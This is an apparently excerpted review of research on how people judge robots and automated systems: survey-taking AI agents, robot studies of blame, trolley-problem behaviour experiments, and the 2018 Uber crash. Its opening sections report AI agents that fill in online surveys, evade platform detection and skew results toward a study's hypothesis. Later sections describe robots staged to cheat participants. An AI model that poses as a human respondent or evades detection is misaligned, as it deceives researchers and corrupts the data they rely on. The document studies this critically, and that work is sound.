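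The worst finding for vignette research is that the program could guess a study's hypothesis. Westwood gave it an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack non-democracies than democracies. It identified the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, and its answers supported the hypothesis more strongly than people's had in a recent replication, by 24 percentage points. A program like this one exaggerates the effect the researcher hoped to find, whereas careless human respondents usually weaken it.

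Westwood showed that such a program can work, but not how many are in use. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who consults a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey once given the link, and an agent that maintains its own panel account for months without detection. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter.

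Attempts to find such agents in real data have had mixed success. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of unusual response times. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* compared the data with an offline dataset from a similar task and rejected the inference. The original team accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but added videos of bots completing three typical experiments.

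Several teams have tried to count how many online survey responses involve AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, with about 50 people on each. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, and *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* covered seven platforms. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used the most direct method, matching ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of those workers' submissions.

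| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Respondents flagged for using a language model | 8% | 83.7% |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Respondents who failed AI-detection tests | 6% | About 40% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Automated respondents | 1% or less | 11–16% |
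| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | Not studied |

The rates differ partly because the teams counted different things. The tests behind the second row also flagged 2.4% of people whom the researchers had verified in person, so the true Prolific figure there is probably below 6%. Prolific funded the study in the third row and built the detector it used, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outsiders cannot check the tool. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though this does not prove they used a chatbot.

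Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in chatbot-assisted submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Half of those submissions involved ratings or multiple-choice answers, which make up most of a typical vignette study and which Prolific's open-text detector does not screen. The estimate leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used.

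The crash study in China that put its questions to GPT-4 provides a way to estimate how much AI-written answers would distort the results. People gave the machine 1.49 points more blame than the human, and GPT-4 gave it 2.92 points more. If GPT-4 had secretly written 1% of the human answers, the gap would have been 1.50 points. At 10% it would have been 1.63, and at 40%, the MTurk rate in the table's second row, 2.06. The distortion is probably tolerable for now in a study that uses a good panel, but a new vignette study on unscreened MTurk workers would be hard to believe.

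Much of the field's best-known evidence predates the problem of AI-generated survey answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and programs that can take a whole survey alone came later. The Moral Machine had collected answers from 1.3 million people by 2017, and Bigman and Gray collected theirs between April and July 2019. The mine experiments up to 2021, the randomisation studies and the work on outcomes and intentions also came out before ChatGPT. The dates of the 2026 studies of bank-robbing AI systems and of harm from generative AI don't rule out such answers. For papers published from 2023 to 2025, the publication date is a poor guide to when the data were collected, because teams often ran their first experiments years earlier.

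### Which results hold up

Researchers have retested few results in this field with both different wording and a different sample. The table includes findings from the mine dilemma, where a phrase mentioning the victim removed the asymmetry in one experiment, and from *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which compared human and robot pilots in the United States, Japan and Germany.

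| Result | With different wording or options | With different people |
|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | Holds with an equal option, on sliders and from each perspective; weaker when a random draw is available | Holds in all 130 Moral Machine countries |
| Spare the young | Holds on sliders; about 80% prefer equal treatment when it is an option | Holds in all 130 countries when people must choose |
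| Spare women, the fit and people of high status | Most people prefer equal treatment | Holds in British and American samples, but only when people must choose |
| Blame a robot more than a human for refusing the sacrifice | Holds in several versions, but not with the victim-centred phrase | Similar in the United States and Japan |
| Permit a robot the sacrifice more readily than a human | Mostly gone in later versions | Gone in the United States, possible in Japan |
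| Condemn the same act equally, whoever did it | Holds in most later mine experiments, but not in 2015 | Holds for pilots in all three countries |
| Assign more responsibility for bad results than for good ones | Reversed | Unknown |

In the pilot study, people in the United States, Japan and Germany all held the human pilot more responsible than the robot, but the size of the difference varied. It was about twice as large in Germany (d = 1.22) as in the United States (d = 0.62), with Japan in between (d = 0.80).

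## Does seeing or meeting the robot change the judgment?

In most studies so far, participants have read about a robot without seeing one move, whereas a patient or pedestrian will deal with an actual machine that has a body and perhaps a voice. Researchers can approach that situation in steps, by adding a picture to the text, then replacing the text with a video, and finally putting the robot in the room. They have run studies at every step, but very few have changed only how the robot is presented. Most comparisons are therefore between separate experiments with different stories and different participants.

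### A face beside the text

The drawings added to the mine dilemma in 2016 gave weak evidence that people judge a humanlike robot much as they judge a man. People tend to find a robot creepy when it looks almost but not quite human, a dip in liking known as the uncanny valley. In *Moral Uncanny Valley*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) suspected that this creepiness would also lower people's opinion of the robot's moral decisions.

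Participants read several footbridge-style sacrificial dilemmas, each with a picture of the decision-maker. The picture showed a healthy man, Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or "iClooney", which is Sonny blended with a human face. Each participant saw only one of the four, which either always made consequentialist choices or always made deontological ones. Participants rated how moral each decision was from 1 to 7.

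The first study had 150 participants, recruited in a public library in Finland, and the second had 398 on Mechanical Turk. In both, people rated decisions by Sonny and iClooney as less moral than the same decisions by the man and Asimo (p = .02 and .003). The gap in the second study works out at about 0.4 points. Participants in that study also rated keeping to the rule 1.1 points more moral than sacrificing someone, a difference almost three times as large.

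Laakasuo and his co-authors suggest that people may have reacted to not knowing whether they were looking at a person or a machine. Creepiness may not explain the judgments, since iClooney was the creepier of the two androids but people didn't judge its decisions significantly more harshly than Sonny's.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023), a preregistered follow-up, found a different pattern again. In its first study, 624 people on Prolific saw a full-body image of a man or one of four robots. Appearance had no significant effect overall (p = .17). The creepy robots were rated lower than the others when they sacrificed someone, but higher when they kept to the rule (interaction p = .03). The effect did not appear in a second study, which used only symbolic faces.

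Three sets of pictures have produced three different patterns of judgment. A company choosing a face for a care robot can reasonably expect the face to matter a little, but these experiments don't show which face would make people more lenient.

### A robot tells the mine story

*Effect of scenario media on human-robot interaction evaluation* (Xu, Ng and colleagues, 2012) compared text, video and live interaction in a controlled experiment and found that the medium influenced several aspects of how well people accepted social robots. However, an early pilot study, *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods*, found moderate to high agreement between people's opinions of a live robot and a filmed one when the robot fetched an object, approaching from different directions. Neither study involved a moral decision, and people can probably judge from a video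 whether a robot has come too close more easily than whether it deserves punishment.

The closest study to a moral version is *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021). In it, Nao, a small humanoid robot, told participants the mine story in the first person. Nao said it had been inspecting the rails when it saw the runaway train, and asked participants whether they would flip the switch. It then said it had not flipped the switch, so one miner lived and four died. With half of the participants, Nao reported this flatly. With the others, it looked down, turned its eyes blue and said it felt guilty and ashamed.

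Two groups watched the robot Nao in short online videos, and a third sat alone with it in a laboratory in Eindhoven, where experimenters controlled it from another room. Participants rated how much blame and punishment the robot deserved, and how capable of thinking and feeling it seemed. Lee and colleagues then tested whether these impressions predicted the blame and punishment ratings, and the table gives the p-values.

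| | US, online | Netherlands, online | Netherlands, lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 108 | 106 | 106 |
| Average blame for the deaths (1–7) | 3.13 | 2.59 | Not reported |
| Average punishment for the deaths (1–7) | 2.64 | 2.18 | Not reported |
| Does perceived mind predict blame? | p = .07 | p = .30 | p = .79 |
| Does perceived mind predict punishment? | p = .004 | p = .049 | p = .74 |
| Feeling seen in the emotional robot (1–7) | 4.06 | 3.68 | 3.79 |
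| Feeling seen in the unemotional robot (1–7) | 2.72 | 2.06 | 2.20 |
| Would flip the switch | 35% | 25% | 67% |

The data give poor support to Lee and colleagues' conclusions that people may punish a robot but not blame it, and that they are more likely to punish it online than in person.

The first claim, that participants would punish the robot but not blame it, conflicts with the averages. Both online groups gave the robot slightly more blame than punishment, and not much of either. The claim comes from the p-values in the middle of the table, which show whether perceived mind predicted blame and punishment, not how much blame or punishment participants assigned. If every participant had demanded the maximum punishment, perceived mind could not have predicted punishment, because the answers would not have varied. The contrast between blame and punishment also depends on which variables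 the model includes. When the researchers added what each participant would have done at the switch, the American model for blame became significant too (p < .001).

Lee and colleagues write that people in the lab "were neither willing to blame nor punish the robot", but the paper doesn't give the lab averages needed to show this. The only support it reports is that perceived mind didn't predict the ratings there. Some lab participants must have been willing, because those whose anger or disgust rose more during the session assigned more blame and punishment (correlations between .26 and .40). That couldn't happen if everyone had chosen the lowest score.

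As with the two robots drawn for the 2016 mine study, the claim needs a direct comparison, which Lee and colleagues did not make. The Dutch online result was barely significant (p = .049), and an exact repeat would miss significance about half the time even if the effect were real and as large as it looked. Lee and colleagues also did not randomly assign people to settings. The lab volunteers came from a university's participant database and about half were women, whereas women made up about a third of the Dutch online group. The researchers also mention that people who have just met the experimenters may be reluctant to recommend punishing their robot.

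Two of the models also conflict with the abstract's explanation, which attributes punishment to the robot's perceived lack of feeling. In the American model that included participants' own choices, people who saw more feeling in Nao wanted to punish it more. The Dutch online model implies the same for people who gave the robot an average score for agency.

### Who would have flipped the switch?

The last row of the table is the strangest. In the two online studies, 38 of 108 and 27 of 106 participants said they would flip the switch. In the lab, 71 of 106 said they would, 25 said they would not, and 10 did not know. Taken at face value, these results mean that sitting in a room with a small robot made the Dutch participants more than twice as likely to choose the consequentialist option. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference.

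It is more likely that the online answers were miscoded and the figures count the people who would have left the switch alone. In that case, 65% of the Americans and 75% of the Dutch online group would have flipped it. The Dutch online figure would then nearly match the Dutch lab figure, which is 74% excluding the undecided. The corrected American figure would also equal the 65% who called switching permissible for a human in the first mine experiment, although participants there answered a different question.

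The slip also matters for the blame ratings. In the American study, people who would have flipped the switch blamed Nao more for leaving it alone (3.01) than people who would have done the same as Nao (2.18). If the two groups' labels were swapped in the analysis, people blamed the robot more when they agreed with it, which would be odd. If the slip affected only the reported shares, the finding stands. Both averages are also below the 3.13 reported for the whole American sample, which is impossible if everyone belonged to one group or the other. Someone would have to check the raw data before relying on any of these numbers.

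The evidence on how people rated Nao's mind is stronger. In all three studies, the apology raised how much feeling people saw in the robot by 1.3 to 1.6 points, and the Dutch groups gave nearly the same scores on screen and in person. Their agency scores were just as close (5.04 and 5.02 for the emotional robot). This is some evidence that meeting a robot doesn't make people see much more mind in it than watching it on video does.

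The lab study still relied on a vignette. Participants met a Nao robot, but it had not actually let anyone die. It told them a story about a coal mine, and they presumably knew it was a story.

### Robots that cheat the person in front of them

Researchers can have a real robot treat someone unfairly, though they can't stage a mining disaster. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, each student had two minutes to find seven items in a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize, with Robovie as the judge. The robot announced that the students had failed, however well they did. According to TIME, when students objected, it gave replies such as "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that."

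The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes students arguing with the robot Robovie, with some accusing it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree, though less than they would a human and more than they would a vending machine.

The 65% represents 26 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. But the remaining 35% is close to the share of online readers, about a third, who rejected the mechanical robot as a target of blame in the first of the 2016 mine experiments. Losing $20 to a robot apparently didn't persuade many people who would have denied online that a machine can be blamed, although no study has asked the same people both in person and online.

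*Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) lists parallel sets of questions about Robovie, a vending machine and a human. The students had just dealt with Robovie but had to imagine a human doing the same thing, so the human-robot gap depends on a vignette within the live experiment, which weakens the comparison. The students also did not need to believe that Robovie had feelings to hold it accountable. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that most thought it could think and half thought of it as conscious, but only about 30% thought it had emotions. This fits the vignette experiments in which agency affected judgments of machines and experience did not.

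*Scammed By Robots*, by Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, describes a 2010 experiment by Elaine Short and colleagues in which people played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot that sometimes declared itself the winner after losing. Players credited the cheating robot with more mental ability than a fair one and found the game more engaging. In a later study by Ullman and colleagues, cheating made a robot, but not a human, seem more intelligent, and made both seem less trustworthy.

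In their own 2025 experiment, Heimann Saadon and colleagues had each of 48 participants bet chocolate coins on finding the ace among three cards, playing against a "Dealer" robot with advice from an "Advisor" robot. Both robots looked like desk lamps and could not speak. For half the participants, the Advisor was right nine times and then wrong in the last round, a double-or-nothing bet in which they lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned to each other and celebrated.

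Of the 24 people who lost this way, 18 talked about the robots' intentions when interviewed, and 16 of those said that the robots had worked together to deceive them. One said that the Advisor "kind of back-stabbed me". Only two attributed the bad advice to a simple mistake. Nobody in the other group, which received good advice throughout, mentioned intentions. Those who lost also reported more negative attitudes to robots in general on all three of the team's scales, with p below .001 on two of them.

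The celebration probably explains much of the effect, because dancing with the opponent made a single wrong tip after nine good ones look like a plot rather than an error. The team did not test the wrong tip without the celebration. Ratings of the Advisor itself changed less than general attitudes did. The paper gives p = .05 for the Advisor's lower warmth rating, but the test statistic corresponds to about .08 in the usual two-sided test. The experiment had no human advisor, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person sooner.

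These live studies establish that people get angry with a robot that cheats them, argue with it in person, and may leave with a lower opinion of robots in general. Vignettes can't establish this because someone reading about a miner has lost nothing and has no one to argue with.

### When the interaction is real

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared how people respond to a human partner and to a machine partner that performs equally well. In the twelve studies that measured responsibility (credit or blame for what happened), people on average assigned less of it to the machine, with an effect size of −0.51 (Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples).

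Zhou and colleagues counted studies as "interaction" even if people only imagined dealing with the partner. Nine of the twelve studies were of this kind, all run online, and they averaged −0.63. The other three took place in a lab in real time and averaged −0.19, with a confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.21. The difference was significant (p = .007). If it holds up, imagined encounters exaggerate how readily people excuse machines.

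Three studies are not many, and the team tested many possible influences one at a time, which makes a chance finding more likely. Every imagined encounter took place online and every real one in a lab, so the data also can't separate the effect of imagining from the effect of being at home. There is stronger evidence for a similar pattern in ratings of qualities such as rapport and empathy. People rated machines much lower than humans in five studies with imagined encounters (−0.71), but there was no significant difference in twelve with real-time encounters (0.08).

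The gap in agency between humans and machines was wider in four studies with face-to-face encounters (−1.25) than in seven conducted through a computer (−0.37). If people assigned responsibility in proportion to agency, the gap in responsibility should also be wide when they meet the machine, but the three lab studies suggest that it is narrow.

These findings don't carry over directly to the crash stories, where readers often blamed a machine more than a human. Those readers were onlookers, while the participants in the reviewed studies were the machine's partners, real or imagined. The review also covers older technology. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. Most of the machines in the included studies followed rules, used older machine learning or had a hidden human operator.

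### The missing experiment

None of these teams randomly assigned people to see the same moral event in text, on video or live. Xu and colleagues compared all three media but did not use a moral event. Lee and colleagues used a moral event, but they had no text version and did not assign people randomly. In a related project, *When I Choose for You*, Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska have so far tested 20 people who made moral choices on behalf of a person sitting beside them. They plan to replace that person with a robot.

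The study would need an event that researchers can stage, such as Robovie's false verdict, rather than a runaway train. One group would read about the verdict, another would watch it on video, and a third would play the game and lose the $20. Because the third group would both meet the robot and lose money, a fourth group would be needed to separate the two effects. Its members would watch in the room while Robovie gave someone else the false verdict. The team would also need versions with a human judge, to test whether the human-robot asymmetry holds when people see or meet the judge.

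Comparing live encounters with written vignettes takes many participants and a lot of lab time. Suppose the gap between judgments of robots and humans is a quarter of a standard deviation smaller in person than in text. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a team would need about 500 people in each of four groups (robot or human, text or live). The 1,000 people in the live groups would have to come to a lab, and at 15 minutes each, their sessions would take 250 hours, not counting the time to answer questions.

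A cheaper first step would be to repeat Lee and colleagues' study with people from a single pool, randomly assigning half to the video and half to the lab, and to report average blame and punishment for each group. With 106 people per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.4.

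## Do hypothetical choices predict real ones?

The students who lost $20 to Robovie were reacting to something a machine had done to them. Vignette answers may not predict such reactions, for two reasons. People may not do what they say they would do, and they may respond differently to a machine that has really hurt somebody than to one in a story. Psychologists have tested whether people act as they say they would in experiments involving mice, electric shocks, children's meals and small sums of money. No robot or driverless car makes a decision in any of those experiments, so they bear on judgments of machines only by analogy.

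### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave 208 students ten sacrificial dilemmas online and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how morally appropriate the consequentialist choice was in each. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and made a choice they had reason to think was real. An electroshock machine was wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter said that after 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

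Another 83 students answered the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the two cages of live mice and were asked, "Would you press the button?" Of these students, 66% said yes, while 84% of those in the lab pressed it. The leading theory in the field attributes the refusal to harm one for the sake of many to emotion. If it is right, the live mice should have produced more refusals than the description did.

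Students' ratings on the ten dilemmas predicted what the readers said they would do about the mice, but not what the students in the lab did. Bostyn and colleagues report an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of pressing rise as a student's average rating of the consequentialist choices goes up. It was 2.14 for the readers (p = .030) and 1.35 in the lab (p = .406). If the ratio applies to one point on the scale, a student in the lab whose rating was one point above average would have had about an 88% chance of pressing, compared with 84% for the average student.

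Students who had favoured consequentialist choices in hypothetical dilemmas pressed the button sooner, doubted themselves less and felt less uncomfortable. Primary psychopathy and enjoyment of hard thinking both went with consequentialist answers to the hypothetical dilemmas, as earlier research had found, but neither predicted who pressed the button.

### The objections

Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that the 2018 paper had not compared the two odds ratios directly, an omission that also weakens the claims about the drawn robots in the mine and about Nao. They ran the comparison and found no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said the study was much too small for that test. But they maintained that the lab result was still good evidence of no link, because the lab sample had at least a 97% chance of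 detecting a link as strong as the one among the readers.

That figure looks too optimistic. The test statistic in the 2018 paper implies a 95% confidence interval for the lab odds ratio of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the readers' 2.14. With that much uncertainty, the lab study would have detected a ratio of 2.14 only a little more than half the time. Only about 30 students refused to press, which left little variation to predict. The paper also reports a Bayes factor of 5.61 for no link, meaning the data were 5.61 times as likely if there was no link as if there was one. But the calculation assumed that any link would probably be very strong, with an odds ratio above 5 or below one-fifth, and a modest link is hard to tell from none when compared with effects of that size. The mouse experiment is therefore compatible with no link or a fairly strong one.

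Plunkett and Greene (2019) agreed that hypothetical judgments cannot replace the study of real decisions, but thought the data should be analysed further. Students had rated the deontological choice as well as the consequentialist one, and when Plunkett and Greene combined the two ratings into one score, they found a borderline link with behaviour in the lab. Bostyn and Roets rejected the combined score, partly because the two ratings didn't vary by the same amount.

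Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, raised the objection that matters most for studies of machines. Nobody in the study said whether pressing was morally right, which is what most dilemma research asks. The readers predicted what they would do, and the students in the lab either pressed or didn't. The only moral judgments in the study were about ten other stories. Colman and his co-authors also doubted that students who had heard of Stanley Milgram's fake shocks would believe these shocks were real. Only 12 students said they had been certain that no shock would come, but the average student had been 55% sure of it. Bostyn and Roets answered that leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results.

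Another group of critics accepted the finding but denied that it threatened dilemma research. They argued that few people ever face such a choice while everyone judges those who do, and that hypothetical dilemmas can show how people make these judgments. Bostyn and Roets agreed with most of this, but replied that everyday choices resemble trolley problems more often than the critics supposed, and gave white lies as an example. They accepted that knowing how people think about hypothetical dilemmas is valuable even if it predicts nothing about behaviour.

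In an earlier experiment, Colman's group used a dilemma involving real meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Five children would lose a meal unless participants clicked a switch, which would make one other child lose a meal instead. The difference between hypothetical and real choices was in the opposite direction.

| Who chose, and what was at stake | Said they would sacrifice the one | Did so |
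|---|---|---|
| Students, shocks to mice | 66% | 84% |
| British participants, children's meals | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese participants, children's meals | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets suggest that taking away a benefit differs from inflicting pain. The meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children gained overall whatever participants chose, and the loss came weeks later on another continent. This may well be right. If so, researchers can't correct a stated answer by adding a fixed number of points, because even the direction of the error depends on what is at stake.

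### Real shocks to people

After an experiment with mice and fake shocks, Bostyn's group used people and real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 794 participants. According to Bostyn's *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas, including one about bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. The three were working with the researchers, but their pain was real.

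The first study varied how close the participant had to come to the victim. Some had to walk over to the third person and press a button on their shoulder, and others could act from a distance. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024) had already reported this study separately, with 438 participants, in *Beyond Hypotheticals*. The second study varied whether the possible victims were men or women. Neither change had a significant effect on what people did.

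This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour, "moderately" according to the paper and to a "very modest" degree according to Bostyn's own essay. The larger sample may explain why this team found a link that had not appeared in the mouse experiment.

After their first choice, participants watched the shocks being delivered and then faced the same decision again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. One participant said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." Others gave reasons that fit neither side of the trolley debate. Some thought two people shocked together could at least console each other, and some wanted to leave the matter to fate so they would not be responsible for the victim.

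Bostyn adds that the researchers could not predict a person's second choice from the first. This is consistent with two-thirds of people making the same choice both times. If about 79% of people choose one option each time and the two choices are unrelated, about 67% (0.79 × 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.21) will make the same choice twice by chance. A stable preference for saving the larger number would have produced more repetition than that. If a real choice made a few minutes earlier could not predict a person's second choice, a questionnaire completed two weeks earlier is unlikely to predict it well.

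Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used a much longer delay and much lower stakes. He recruited 301 people from the Prolific panel who had answered six hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier. Each received a $1 bonus and decided, in 15 scenarios, whether a trolley would destroy the bonuses on the main track or those on the side track. One randomly chosen scenario was carried out with real participants' bonuses, and the person who decided it kept their own dollar.

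People who had always chosen the smaller loss in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely to do so again. But some of those scenarios had nothing on one track, so participants could choose an outcome in which nobody lost anything. When Dickinson counted only scenarios in which someone would lose either way, the difference fell to 7 points and was not significant in the usual two-sided test. About 87% of participants chose the smaller loss in all of those scenarios, so there was again little variation to predict.

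Dickinson also calls the results of the mouse research mixed, and cites a 2025 replication by Bostyn's group among the criticism. Together, the experiments suggest that people's hypothetical answers only weakly predict their later choices.

### One person and a group

Bostyn and Roets convert the mouse readers' odds ratio into a correlation of about 0.21, and the same conversion gives about 0.08 for the students in the lab. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.1 small and 0.3 moderate, so the two descriptions of the shock experiments suggest correlations in that range.

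Even a correlation of 0.3 is a poor guide to what one person will do. Suppose half of participants lean towards consequentialist answers to hypothetical dilemmas and half make the consequentialist choice in the lab. With a correlation of 0.3, 65% of those who lean that way in their answers will make the consequentialist choice in the lab, as will 35% of the others. Guesses based on participants' answers would then be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be right 55% of the time.

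A survey can predict how many people in a group will act without predicting which ones. If 60 people in 100 say they would press a button and 60 press it, the group forecast is correct, even if those who said yes were no more likely to press than those who said no. Survey answers may also identify the people most likely to press but underestimate how many will, as would happen if having the mice in the room made everyone readier to press. The group forecasts in the table above were off by 11 to 24 points. Errors of that size are tolerable when the question is whether most people would spare five mice, but not when it is whether most Chinese participants would click.

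Most studies of machine morality compare responses to two versions of a story, and the difference between them can be accurate even when the responses themselves are not. For example, if people overstate their blame for a robot and for a repairman by the same 10 points, the gap between the two stays the same. Poor prediction of individual behavior is therefore not, on its own, a serious objection to a vignette experiment.

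There is some evidence that a difference between versions of a dilemma disappears when the stakes become real, which is a more serious objection. Colman and colleagues ran two versions of the meals dilemma, one with a switch and one modelled on the footbridge case, where participants had to drag a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. Participants judged the footbridge version less permissible, as people usually do in hypothetical dilemmas, but the number who actually did it did not differ significantly between versions. Colman and colleagues rightly warn that this doesn't prove the two rates were equal. In the shock experiment, having to touch the victim's shoulder also made no significant difference. The contrast between pushing a man and throwing a switch is among the most familiar results in dilemma research, and two attempts to find something like it in behaviour failed.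 No one has tested whether the contrast between a robot and a human appears in behaviour.

### Approving of a car and buying it

In surveys about driverless cars, people's answers conflict in a way that looks like a gap between what they say and what they do. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted others to buy such cars but would rather ride in one that always protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice and said it would make them less likely to buy a car.

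Participants in these surveys said what they thought was moral and what they would buy, but both questions were hypothetical, and nobody actually bought a car or turned one down. The two answers don't contradict each other. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a self-sacrificing car adds 1 unit of risk to its owner's life and removes 3 units from the lives of everyone else in town combined. If everyone owns one, each person takes on 1 extra unit as a passenger and is spared about 3 as a pedestrian, so everyone is better off. But each owner could avoid the extra unit by switching to a car that protects its passengers, and would still benefit from everyone else's self-sacrificing cars. A person can therefore sincerely want everyone to own self-sacrificing cars and still prefer a passenger-protecting one for themselves.

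The surveys don't show whether people would be as reluctant when actually buying a car. The experiments with mice, meals and shocks offer little help because the people choosing had nothing to lose themselves. In a closer parallel, cited by Bostyn and colleagues, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) found that people were more willing to hurt others for money when the money and the harm were real than when they only imagined the choice. If car buyers behave similarly, the surveys may understate how strongly they would favour their own safety.

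On the other hand, crash rules may matter less to real buyers than to survey respondents. A survey question describes a car only by the rule it follows in a very rare crash, so respondents have nothing else to judge it by. A buyer also considers price, comfort and how often the car crashes, and may never learn how it would choose between one passenger and ten pedestrians. People booking a driverless taxi have even less reason to find out.

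A proper test would record people's stated views and then track what the same people buy or ride in, ideally when they can choose between two services whose crash rules they know. Neither the 2016 surveys nor any of the experiments described above did this. Yet the Moral Machine team's practical argument, that people won't buy cars whose rules they find unpalatable, depends on stated views predicting purchases. For now, the argument rests on what people say they would buy, and the mouse and meal experiments give reason to distrust such answers.

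### From one's own choice to blame for a machine

In the mouse and shock experiments, participants caused the harm themselves. Some chose as they did because they dreaded being responsible, a worry that people reading about a robot in a mine don't have. The finding that people mispredict their own conduct therefore doesn't show that they misreport how much blame they assign.

Critics have defended hypothetical dilemmas as a way to study how we judge others, and their argument is stronger for machines' decisions than for the mouse experiment. Most people will learn of a machine's fatal decision from the news. Their real response will be an opinion formed after reading a few paragraphs about strangers, which is close to what a participant in a vignette study does.

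Knowing that the harm is real might change the judgment. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, compared moral judgments of a trolley problem on paper with judgments of a corresponding live one, in which the victims were quiz participants who could lose their winnings, and reported that the judgments differed. The study compared judgments in both settings, but the stakes were small and no machine was involved. The comparisons of online and live encounters with robots can't show whether judgments about robots differ in the same way, because the teams didn't assign people to the two settings at random.

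The say-do problem applies fully when blame ratings are used to predict actions such as complaining, suing or refusing to ride, which take time or money and depend on many things besides blame. The average human-robot asymmetry in blame is d = 0.25. Suppose that blame correlates with complaining at 0.3, about as moderately as what people said correlated with what they did in the shock experiments. If the robot affects complaints only through blame, the expected difference in complaints is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 standard deviations. A team would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

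## How have people responded when real machines caused harm?

The vignette studies give fairly clear reason to expect that after a crash, people will blame an automated car at least as much as they would a human driver, assign some blame to the company behind it, and blame any human who was supposed to be supervising. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people made allowances for difficult driving conditions but blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers regardless. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants accepted that a driver had become less able to step in but still blamed mainly the driver.

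Real crashes are only a loose test of this forecast. Pollsters have mostly asked people how safe they feel rather than whom they blame, so much of the evidence consists of decisions by investigators, prosecutors and regulators.

### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the modified Volvo, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

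The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its designers had not accounted for jaywalkers, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and because it discarded its record of her earlier movements whenever the label changed, it couldn't predict her path. It detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. It waited one second, then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

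Uber relied on the operator, Vasquez, to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, the braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

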